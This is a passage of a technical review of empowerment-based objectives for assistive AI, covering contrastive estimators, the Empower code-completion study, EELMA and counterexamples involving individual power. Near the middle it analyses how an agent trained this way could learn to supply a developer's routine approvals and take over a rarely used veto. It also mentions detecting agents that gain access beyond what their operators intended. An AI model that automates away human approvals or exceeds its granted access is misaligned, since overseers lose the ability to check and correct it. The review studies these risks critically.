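The formula for effective empowerment contains no maximum, unlike the original quantity, which Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call potential empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They illustrate the difference with a hiker, whose potential empowerment is highest at the top of a mountain, where many trails begin, but whose effective empowerment comes from walking down one trail or another.

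Dropping the maximum makes the calculation much easier. An agent can estimate effective empowerment using only examples of what the person did and what happened next, whereas finding a capacity requires it to consider even actions the person never tries.

Myers and colleagues also consider effective empowerment a better aim, since it helps people reach the states they want instead of all possible states. An assistant scores nothing for unlocking a door that nobody uses. The disadvantage is that predictable actions add nothing to the score, however important they are. If a driver always brakes at a red light, anyone who knows the light is red learns nothing from seeing them brake. Braking then has zero effective empowerment, and an assistant could take it over without lowering its score for that moment. This can be useful when the predictable action is a chore, and *Training LLM Agents to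 Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to an assistant that writes the predictable parts of a text.

### Estimating it from examples

The formula uses the ratio of a later state's probability given the human's action to its probability when the action is unknown. These probabilities are hard to model directly when states are something like images. Myers and colleagues instead use contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to match situations with what followed them.

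A network has to match descriptions of situations, and the actions taken in them, with the states that followed. Only one of two versions of the network sees the human's action. If seeing the action makes the matching easier, the action carried information about the future.

In practice, the method turns each card into a list of numbers. It learns $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$ for a situation with both parties' actions, $\phi'(s,a^R)$ for the same situation without the human's action, and $\psi(g)$ for a later state $g$. Training makes the product $\phi^T\psi$ large for pairs that belong together and small for other pairs. With perfect training, the products become

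$$\phi(s,a^R,a^H)^T\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1P(g)}$$

$$\phi'(s,a^R)^T\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R)}{C_2P(g)}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Subtracting the second from the first removes $P(g)$, the overall frequency of the later state. What is left is the logarithm of the required ratio, plus a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The agent's reward is therefore

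$$r=\big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^T\psi(g)$$

Suppose a person in a hallway is equally likely to turn left into the kitchen or right into the study. If they end up in the kitchen, that outcome had a probability of 1 given their left turn, and 1/2 without knowing which way they turned. The agent's reward is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. If boxes block both doors, the person stays in the hallway whichever way they turn. The ratio is then 1 and the reward is zero, so the agent has a reason to move the boxes.

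The agent alternates between improving these estimates and using them as a reward for reinforcement learning. Myers and colleagues found that including the robot's own action in both versions helped considerably, especially on harder tasks. They suggest that including it removes some of the uncertainty about what caused the later state.

### The link to reward

Effective empowerment would be a poor objective if it had nothing to do with getting what one wants. Myers and colleagues prove a connection for people who choose better actions more often, with a number $\beta$ that measures how strongly they favour them. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and at high values they nearly always pick the best action. If $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward such people obtain, averaged over possible goals, then for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

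$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

High effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. For example, if effective empowerment is 0.01 nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats) and $\beta$ is 1, the average reward is at least 0.27 out of a maximum of 1. With $\beta=10$, the same effective empowerment guarantees only 0.027.

The proof first shows that, over a long enough horizon, people's actions can't carry more information about the future than about the goal. It then puts an upper limit on the information they carry about the goal. People with different goals act differently only if some actions are worth more to them than others, and the size of that difference depends on the reward they can get.

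The proof assumes that the human and the robot can eventually reach every state from any other. For a fixed goal, the state in the distant future then doesn't depend on what the person does now. The person's action still carries information about that state, but only because both depend on the goal. Someone who picks up a tennis racket today is more likely to be on a tennis court next month, although picking it up today doesn't put them there. In the limit that the theorem uses, effective empowerment therefore measures how well actions reveal goals more than how much they influence the world. This happens because mutual information, unlike capacity, doesn't distinguish causes from correlations.

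The other main assumption is that goals are spread uniformly over states, so people are as likely to want a flooded kitchen as a clean one. Myers and colleagues say the argument extends to other distributions with a correction for the states people want more often. But calculating that correction would require already knowing a good deal about people's goals.

Ji and colleagues later proved a similar guarantee for potential empowerment. In a world with a finite number of states, potential empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent can adapt to an unknown reward, provided that the possible rewards don't favour any direction over another. If they favour some directions, a state with high empowerment may give the agent no ability to adapt. In worlds with continuous states, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the ability to adapt is arbitrarily small.

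### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues first tested their method on the grid with movable blocks. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as Assistance via Empowerment but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it earned clearly higher rewards than Assistance via Empowerment, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate a player stood in for the human, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. In the table, "reward inference" means an assistant that tries to learn the human's reward from their behaviour.

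| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in every kitchen, beating the random assistant by between 21 and 40 per cent. The random assistant is the most useful baseline because the other methods were at best slightly better than it and sometimes much worse. The results show that effective empowerment can help in a game where earlier methods struggle, but not that it would beat goal inference that worked well.

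In Coordination Ring, the trained assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. An assistant trained only to finish dishes quickly might have filled the other pot. Following the human's lead is what one would hope for from an agent trained to value the effects of the human's actions.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used small simulated worlds. Only the Lunar Lander study included real people. Later researchers have mostly used effective empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applied it to language models, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) used it to study how an assistant affects people it isn't trying to help.

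### What the algorithms need in practice

These methods avoid asking what the person wants, but they need a lot of other information. Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can try out actions from the current state. Franzmeyer and colleagues' method needs a description of how the leader behaves, or enough observations to work it out. Myers and colleagues' method needs a record of the human's actions, which may be hard to get outside a game. In a real kitchen, for example, a camera records movements, and someone has to decide which of them count as separate actions.

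The agents also need training. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained theirs for 50 million steps in the foraging game. Myers and colleagues' assistant learns by trial and error alongside the human, which is tolerable when the human is simulated. Du and colleagues dealt with this by training each copilot on 500 games with a simulated player before a real person used it. This makes it practical for people to take part, but it requires a reasonable simulation of a person first.

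The horizon has to suit the task. If it is too short, a helper can block a dead end that contains the leader's goal, but a method that works with a horizon of two steps may fail with six. Myers and colleagues found that a greedy version of their agent, which ignored future empowerment, did far worse than one with $\gamma=0.9$.

If the agent has other goals, the designer also has to weigh empowerment against them. In Lunar Lander, too low a weight would make the empowerment bonus irrelevant, and too high a weight produced a copilot that didn't land. Myers and colleagues didn't need a weight in their experiments because their assistant had no other reward, but a household robot would need one because it would at least have to avoid breaking things.

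Researchers can choose these settings in a game because they know the goal and can count how often the player reaches it. Du and colleagues chose their weight by the number of successful landings, and Franzmeyer and colleagues could recommend a longer horizon because they knew where the apple was. Designers of an assistant for users with unknown goals would have to tune it on tasks with known goals and hope that the same settings work elsewhere.

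## A coding assistant trained to empower its user

Code completion is one of the few settings in which many people already work with an assistive program. As someone types, the program suggests the next stretch of code, and the person accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis and colleagues (2025), used this setting to train language models with a method called Empower, which builds on effective empowerment. The method addresses the problem that suggestions often begin well but continue with a wrong guess about what the person wants, so a person who accepts a large block then has to repair part of it. Because asking what the person intends would interrupt the work, Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the person has a choice to make.

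### Writing the predictable part

A language model gives a likelihood for each possible next token, which is a word, a symbol or a fragment of one. The surprise of a token with likelihood $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a likelihood of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and a nearly certain token has almost none. Empower uses these surprises to prepare training examples:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
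2. Have a language model compute the surprise of each token that actually comes after the cut.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a threshold $\eta$.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation when it sees the text before the cut.

If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut and $\hat\pi$ is the language model, the length of the continuation is the largest $i$ for which

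$$\sum_{k=1}^{i}\log_2\frac{1}{\hat\pi(\ell_{n+k}\mid\ell_{1:n+k-1})}<\eta$$

As an invented example, suppose the text before the cut ends with `for i in range(` and the program continues as follows.

| Next piece of the program | Likelihood | Surprise (bits) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| `):` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| New line and indent | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
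| `if` | 0.30 | 1.74 | 1.84 |
| `a[i]` | 0.60 | 0.74 | 2.58 |
| `%` | 0.10 | 3.32 | 5.90 |

With a threshold of 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the loop's first line and stop, which leaves the person to decide what the loop does. With a threshold of 4, it also learns to write `if a[i]`, which commits the loop to testing each item. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 in their simulations and 4 in their study with people.

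The continuation doesn't always stop at a decision, because small surprises add up in the running total. If every token has a likelihood of 97 per cent, for example, a threshold of 0.32 stops the continuation after seven tokens.

All of this happens before training. The finished assistant imitates the examples and does not calculate empowerment while someone is using it. The method requires neither a record of which suggestions people accepted nor trial and error with a human. Unlike an agent that maximises transfer empowerment, the assistant gets no reward for gaining influence or compliance.

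### From influence to surprise

The derivation starts with the effective empowerment of the human's next token, $\ell^H_{n+1}$, which is the information it carries about the later text, $\ell^+$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\ell_{1:n})=I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+\mid\ell_{1:n})$$

Myers and colleagues summed this kind of information over a whole interaction. Ellis and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, which keeps only the present moment. The simplification matters because the theorem connecting effective empowerment to reward requires $\gamma$ close to 1, so it doesn't apply to Empower.

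Next, they write the mutual information as a difference of two entropies and drop the second:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+\mid\ell_{1:n})=H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})-H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell^+,\ell_{1:n})\le H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})$$

What remains is the uncertainty about the next token, an upper bound on its influence. Computing it exactly would require the probabilities of everything this person might type, so a language model stands in for the person. Entropy is also an average over all possible tokens, while the training data contain only the one that came next. Ellis and colleagues use the surprise of that single token as an estimate of the average:

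$$\hat H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})\approx-\log\hat\pi(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})$$

Finally, the algorithm adds up surprises over a run of tokens, although the derivation concerns one.

The one-sample estimate is noisy. If a programmer writes `<` nine times in ten at a certain point and `<=` otherwise, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when the example contains `<` and 3.32 bits when it contains `<=`. The 0.15-bit estimate may be lower than the true influence, so the estimate is no longer an upper bound. Ellis and colleagues call it a rough approximation that works well in practice for choosing completions.

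An upper bound on influence can exceed the actual influence, but this one is exact when the later text still contains the token. There is then no uncertainty about the token once we know the later text, so the second entropy is zero and effective empowerment equals the token's entropy.

Measuring influence over later text counts every difference in wording. A programmer who is equally likely to name a variable `total` or `s` has a full bit of influence over the text but none over what the program does. If we measured influence over the program's behaviour, the bound would be loose, and how surprising a choice is would be a poor guide to its influence. The choice between `<` and `<=` is more predictable than the variable name, but it can determine whether the program is correct.

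A typing mistake may have high surprise without reflecting a choice, and so may standard code that the language model happens not to know. Ellis and colleagues don't separate these cases from real decisions, but they say that real-world code may need a more robust estimate of likelihood than competition problems did. Stopping before a typing mistake does little harm, because the person just keeps typing. The opposite error, completing a predictable token that matters, is more worrying because the person has to notice it.

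### A simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on solutions to 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. Language models wrote all the solutions, although the method is meant to learn from human-written text. The researchers kept the incorrect solutions. In the main simulation, Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, both wrote the solutions and played the programmer whom the assistants helped.

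The simulated programmer received a problem and worked on it for up to 50 rounds. In each round, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The assistant received only the code so far, and the language model that computed the surprises didn't receive the problem either. The test used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, and a solution counted only if it passed every test case. A second version used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the programmer and write the training text.

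Some baseline assistants were fine-tuned on the same programs, but always on the next 10 or 20 tokens. Others were not fine-tuned and were tested with and without a 10-token limit. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | Fine-tuned, 10 tokens | Untrained, 10 tokens | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
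| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |

Empower did best in all six comparisons. Its lead over the best baseline ranges from 2.0 to 11.2 percentage points, and the smallest lead is only about one standard error of either of the two figures being compared.

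The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* states that Empower raised the success rate by "an average of 192%" over a fine-tuned baseline, but the published rates don't support this. Compared with the 20-token baseline, the average increase is about 117 per cent with Gemma as the programmer and 98 per cent with Llama. Only one pairing, with Llama models in both roles, comes close to 192 per cent. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version omits the figure.

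More importantly, the tables don't include results for the programmer working alone. The programmer was a much larger model than any of the assistants, and only it could see the problem, but it couldn't change code already in the program. An assistant might therefore do well by spoiling fewer programs with bad code. With Llama models in both roles, the programmer accepted only 32 per cent of Empower's suggestions, compared with 54 per cent of those from the untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens, yet it solved nearly twice as many problems with Empower.

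An assistant can look good because the programmer ignored it and solved the problem alone, so Ellis and colleagues also report a score that discounts each success according to how much the programmer had to read and write. Empower has the highest score in every comparison, which shows that it is better than the other assistants. But there is no score for the programmer working alone, so the results don't show whether Empower is better than no assistant.

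### Eighteen programmers

The user study compared two assistants based on Llama 3.1 8B, one using Empower and the other the untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair, and the threshold of 4, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent up to 25 minutes on the problem without help and then up to 15 minutes on it with each assistant. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

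| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

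In the headline results, 78 per cent of participants preferred Empower, which made 38 per cent fewer suggestions than the other assistant and had a 31 per cent higher acceptance rate. That relative increase in acceptance amounts to 1.9 percentage points. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant.

The preference result is fairly convincing for such a small study. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. The p-value of 0.0002 for acceptance is harder to trust. A one-sided test gives about that value if nearly 10,000 suggestions count as independent trials, but only 18 people decided whether to accept them, and one person's decisions are likely to resemble each other. The difference in relevance could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

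Ellis and colleagues attribute the preference to an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more", but the threshold makes this description questionable. A threshold of 0.32 requires the whole continuation to have a likelihood of at least 80 per cent, while a threshold of 4 allows about 6 per cent. For a ten-token continuation, that is an average likelihood of 76 per cent per token. This may be a sensible balance between helping and guessing, but it is a much looser standard than the one in the ICML version's summary, which describes training on "text that it is confident every human would write".

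### Other reasons to prefer it

Participants may have preferred Empower simply because it interrupted them less. The untrained assistant made about 22 suggestions a minute, if participants used the full 15 minutes, and its suggestions were nearly twice as long as Empower's. Empower had also been trained on solutions to programming problems, while the other assistant had no extra training. The study with people can't separate these effects from the effect of choosing where each suggestion stops.

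The simulations partly address this objection. The fine-tuned baselines were trained on the same text as Empower and also made short suggestions. In the version with Llama as the programmer, one baseline was trained on suggestions of random length, between 1 and 30 tokens. Empower beat all of these baselines, so neither short suggestions nor extra training explains its results in the simulations. The stopping point does seem to matter, but stopping when the text becomes hard to predict is a sensible rule whether or not one thinks of it as empowerment.

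A commercial product got a similar result without an empowerment objective. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its completion model on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. The expected reward is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. These figures resemble Empower's 38 and 31 per cent, though the products and baselines differ. Empower's practical advantage is that it needs no users to train on, whereas Cursor could draw on a system handling more than 400 million requests a day.

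Acceptance is in any case a weak measure of help. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot assistant aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the program. Ellis and colleagues don't report that count, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that accepted suggestions were of average length. Each participant would then have accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and kept about 570 characters, compared with 21 suggestions and 1,430 characters from the untrained assistant. Empower would do worse on that measure, but people might still reasonably prefer it, because checking and repairing someone else's code takes effort.

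Users' preference for an assistant is also weak evidence that it empowers them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that, in real chatbot conversations, users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. A coding study with 18 people may not follow the same pattern, but a designer can't assume that people prefer whatever gives them more influence. Neither study of Empower measured the human's effective empowerment, so the claim that the assistant increased it rests on the derivation.

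### Estimating influence from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, by Jinyeop Song and colleagues, introduces EELMA, a program that estimates effective empowerment from text. It measures a language-model agent's influence, but someone could apply the same calculation to a person's edits.

The main difficulty with text is that different words can describe the same situation. A program that counts distinct strings would count "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two outcomes. EELMA first converts each description to a list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning are close together, and then applies the contrastive method of Myers and colleagues. In a small grid world with varied wording, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting strings.

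This approach keeps the term that Empower drops, so an action scores only if knowing it helps predict the future. In the grid world, moves into an obstacle scored much lower than moves that changed the agent's position. In another test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password to reach a website's administration pages. Valid login entries averaged 0.27 bits and invalid ones −0.09. (Estimates can average below zero even though true mutual information can't.) Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps in the estimate to detect when an agent gains access to more than its operators intended.

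Agents with higher empowerment estimates often performed better. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the rank correlation between estimates and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of four areas. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, possibly because the difficult part was reasoning about prices. Pooling the areas gave a correlation of only 0.39.

The exceptions matter for measuring human influence this way. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, small models invented many invalid commands, and each produced a different error message. EELMA counted this as influence, so the weaker models scored higher than the stronger ones in the retail tasks. All of them solved only 3 to 7 per cent of these tasks. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, one model navigated to real websites in 40 per cent of its attempts and scored fairly high despite failing the tasks.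 A programmer who caused a different error with every edit might score well for the same reason.

### Agents that write whole programs

By 2026, many programmers no longer used AI mainly to complete lines of code. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cursor redesigned its product around managing several coding agents at once. In March 2025, Cursor had 2.5 times as many completion users as agent users. According to a later daily.dev summary of a post by Cursor's chief executive, agent users outnumbered completion users two to one, and autonomous agents created 35 per cent of the company's own proposed code changes. These figures come from a company that sells agents, but the shift they describe means that programmers now make their decisions when they write instructions and review the results.

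Empower would need a new stopping point for an agent that writes whole programs. Its training deliberately hides the problem from the language model that estimates surprise, but such an agent has to see the instructions, and a strong model given them can predict much more of what comes next. The predictable stretch may then cover most of the program. That is good assistance if the instructions settle everything the person cares about. If they don't, the agent may fill the gaps with conventional choices that the person would have made differently, and low surprise gives it no reason to stop.

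Reviewing an agent's work is a harder case. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could predict when a person would take an action and take it for them. Suppose a developer approves 98 per cent of an agent's steps. Each approval has a surprise of 0.03 bits, so with a threshold of 0.32 the agent would learn to supply ten approvals in a row before stopping. If the decisions are independent, the developer would have refused at least one of the ten in 18 per cent of cases. With the threshold of 4 used in the study with people, the agent would supply 137 approvals in a row.

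A rarely used veto, like braking at a red light, has little effective empowerment, but its potential empowerment can still be a full bit. An agent that maximised potential empowerment would have a reason to leave the veto in place, but an agent trained by Empower's rule would learn to take it over. A designer could exempt approvals from automation, but would then have to decide by hand which predictable actions matter.

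Stopping is also a bigger problem for an agent than for a completion tool. When a completion tool shows nothing, the person keeps typing. An agent that stops halfway through a long task has to ask a question, which is the interruption Empower was designed to avoid, and the person may not be there to answer. *CollabLLM*, by Wu, Galley and colleagues, handles ambiguous requests differently. It uses simulated conversations to estimate each response's long-term contribution and trains a model on that estimate, so a question can be rewarded if it improves the eventual result. But estimating that contribution requires some measure of what the user was trying to achieve, which Empower doesn't need.

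## Influence without the ability to reach one's goals

The case for maximising human empowerment depends on the premise that more influence over the future helps a person pursue almost any goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* provides some evidence for this. In two of its text puzzles, making the puzzle harder reduced the agents' influence, relative to the maximum possible, and their rewards fell with it. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward under certain assumptions, but they also warn that influence and goals can conflict. For example, having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't hinder the family for that reason.

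Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a more basic problem: a person can have a great deal of influence without being able to reach any of their goals. They show this by comparing empowerment with a measure that counts attainable goals directly.

### Capability and individual power

The measure comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They treat a goal as a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. The agent doesn't try to work out which goal the person has. It starts with a list of candidate goals and a model of how the person would act if they had each one, and calculates how likely they would be to succeed. Their capability for goal $g$ in state $s$ is

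$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts for delay. The calculation works backwards from the goal. With $\gamma=0.9$, a person in the kitchen has a capability of 1 for being there, a person one step away has 0.9, and a person two steps away has 0.81. If a door on the way jams permanently half the time, the last figure falls to about 0.41.

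Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of this formula from six axioms. One requires capability to be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. The axioms leave two functions open, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest ones, which make capability a discounted probability of success.

Individual power adds up the capabilities for all the candidate goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

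A person who can reach any of four goals at once and with certainty has 2 bits of individual power.

The exponent $\zeta$ determines how much the measure favours reliable options. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, explain it with coin tosses. Suppose a person can choose between two certain outcomes. The sum is 2, so they have 1 bit of individual power whatever the exponent. If they can instead choose only between two coin tosses, one leading to A or B and the other to C or D, they can reach each of the four outcomes half the time. With an exponent of 1, the sum is still 2. With an exponent of 2, each capability of 1/2 counts as 1/4, so the sum is 1 and individual power is zero. Empowerment is 1 bit in both situations, because the outcome always shows which option the person chose.

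Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice for the exponent, which their axioms require to be above 1. If each of four outcomes happens a quarter of the time regardless of what the person does, an exponent of 2 gives −2 bits, compared with 2 bits for complete control.

Unlike empowerment, capability accounts for human mistakes. With one setting of Heitzig and Potham's model of human error, a person picks the option they want about 60 per cent of the time when offered six options and 28 per cent of the time when offered twenty. With an exponent of 2, individual power is 1.09 bits for six options and 0.65 for twenty, so the agent would offer about six. Empowerment would instead rise from 2.58 bits for six options to 4.32 for twenty.

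The agent may also have a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the agent obeys at once, the person's capability for each of two possible results is 0.89. If it asks them to confirm first, and starts again when they don't, their capability rises to 0.96. An agent that maximised empowerment would not have this reason.

The experimental evidence for training agents this way is still slight. In the 2025 study, a robot and a simulated human shared a small grid with a locked door, and every open cell was a candidate goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. But opening the door would also increase the human's empowerment over a long enough horizon, so this test doesn't show that individual power is the better objective.

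### The chain from success to influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through two other quantities. Suppose the person has one of $N$ goals, all equally likely, and acts on it for a fixed number of steps. Write $G$ for the goal, $A$ for the person's actions and $\xi$ for the path of states that follows. Then

$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

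The right-hand term is human empowerment, in the closed-loop version that counts whole paths. The term next to it, $I(A\to\xi\mid s)$, is realised influence, which is the information that the person's actual behaviour puts into the path. Realised influence can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over every way the person could behave, including the way they actually do.

Goal revelation, $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, is how much an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching the path. The goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the path can't contain more information about the goal than those actions put there. The arrow in $A\to\xi$ means that realised influence includes the effect of actions on later states but not the effect of states on later actions. Random actions can increase realised influence without revealing anything about the person's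 goal. If the goal and what the person has seen so far fully determine their actions, realised influence and goal revelation are equal.

$B(s)$ is a floor calculated from individual power. Suppose people usually attain their goals, and no path counts as attaining more than one. An observer could then guess a person's goal from what they attained and would usually be right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the least information that would allow such a high rate of correct guesses. If $c=2^{I_h(s)}/N$, the floor is

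$$B(s)=\log_2 N-h_2(1-c)-(1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h_2$ is the entropy of a biased coin, as before. If $c$ is no better than random guessing, the floor is zero. With an exponent of 1 and no discount for delay, $c$ is simply the average chance of success. For four goals that the person attains 90 per cent of the time, the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or 1.37 bits.

To keep the goals separate, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first candidate goal that the person reaches, so someone who walks through the kitchen on the way to the study counts as having failed to reach the study. This rule lowers the floor.

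The chain implies that people who can reliably attain many different goals must also have influence, but people with influence may not be able to reliably attain many goals. The two counterexamples below each show that a different step in the chain does not hold in reverse.

These results come from a preprint whose authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, derived the mathematical results, wrote the code and drafted the text, while one of them directed the work and revised the prose. They used fresh instances of Claude and Google's Gemini to look for errors, and they take full responsibility for the paper. The inequalities rest on established theorems, and the counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

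### Seven useless switches

Suppose a person stands in a hall and wants to be in one of the four rooms leading off it. A panel has a button for each room and seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step, the person can press a button, flip a switch or wait. The agent decides whether the buttons or the switches work.

If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven switches or leave them all alone at each step, which gives eight distinguishable choices. Over three steps, that makes 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, possible paths. If the room buttons work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step and then has to stay there. That makes 12 paths, or 13 including the one where the person stays in the hall throughout.

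| | Switches work | Room buttons work |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable paths | 512 | 13 |
| Human empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Attainable goals | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Individual power | Minus infinity | 2 bits |

An agent that maximised human empowerment would make the switches work and leave the person stuck in the hall. The difference grows with time. Over ten steps, the switches give the person 30 bits of empowerment and the room buttons give 5.36.

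The result also holds under Klyubin and colleagues' original measure, which counts only final states, not whole paths. After three steps, the switches could be in 64 arrangements and the person could be in five places, so the switches would still score higher, by 6 bits to 2.32.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply their criticism to Myers and colleagues' method too, but the example is less damaging to effective empowerment, which counts only what people do. By their own calculation, when only the switches work, a person who wants to reach a room keeps pressing a button that does nothing, so realised influence is zero. An agent that estimated influence from the behaviour of people with different goals would therefore prefer the room buttons. But if people gave up on the buttons and started playing with the switches, the agent would count that as influence.

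The example is also consistent with Myers and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states. Under that assumption, a person is as likely to care about an arrangement of the switches as about being in a particular room, so the switches are worth having. The disagreement is about what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that human goals are few and coarse compared with the number of possible world states. We care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is. This seems right for most everyday tasks, though a painter or a programmer may care about thousands of small details.

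### Two swapped goals

A drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee can illustrate the other counterexample. Nine times in ten it delivers the drink the person ordered, and otherwise it delivers nothing. An observer who sees a drink delivered learns which one the person wanted, which is 1 bit, but learns nothing from a failure. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits.

Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that people who want tea get coffee and vice versa. An observer can still infer from the drink what the person wanted, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. If the two buttons are the only possible actions, realised influence and empowerment also stay at 0.9 bits. But the success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero. An agent that maximised goal revelation, realised influence or empowerment would have no reason to fix the machine.

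Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that if a score doesn't change when outcomes are reassigned among goals, no value of that score can guarantee that people get what they want. The keyboard with scrambled letters discussed earlier is a one-step case of this problem.

The example assumes that people who want tea keep pressing the tea button. After a few wrong drinks, most of them would try the other button, and the success rate would return to 90 per cent. The problem is more serious when people use a system only once, or when they find out much later that they got the wrong result.

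Individual power also depends on how the agent expects people to behave. If the agent's model assumes that people know about the swap when they don't, the agent will calculate a capability of 0.9 for each drink and fail to detect the problem with the machine. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that their guarantee applies to the human in the agent's model, and to the real human only as far as the model is accurate.

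### How often the measures disagree

The two counterexamples are designed to make the measures disagree. To compare the measures in more ordinary conditions, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the person had eight actions, and each action had random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Every outcome was a candidate goal. The person took one step and always chose the action most likely to reach their goal.

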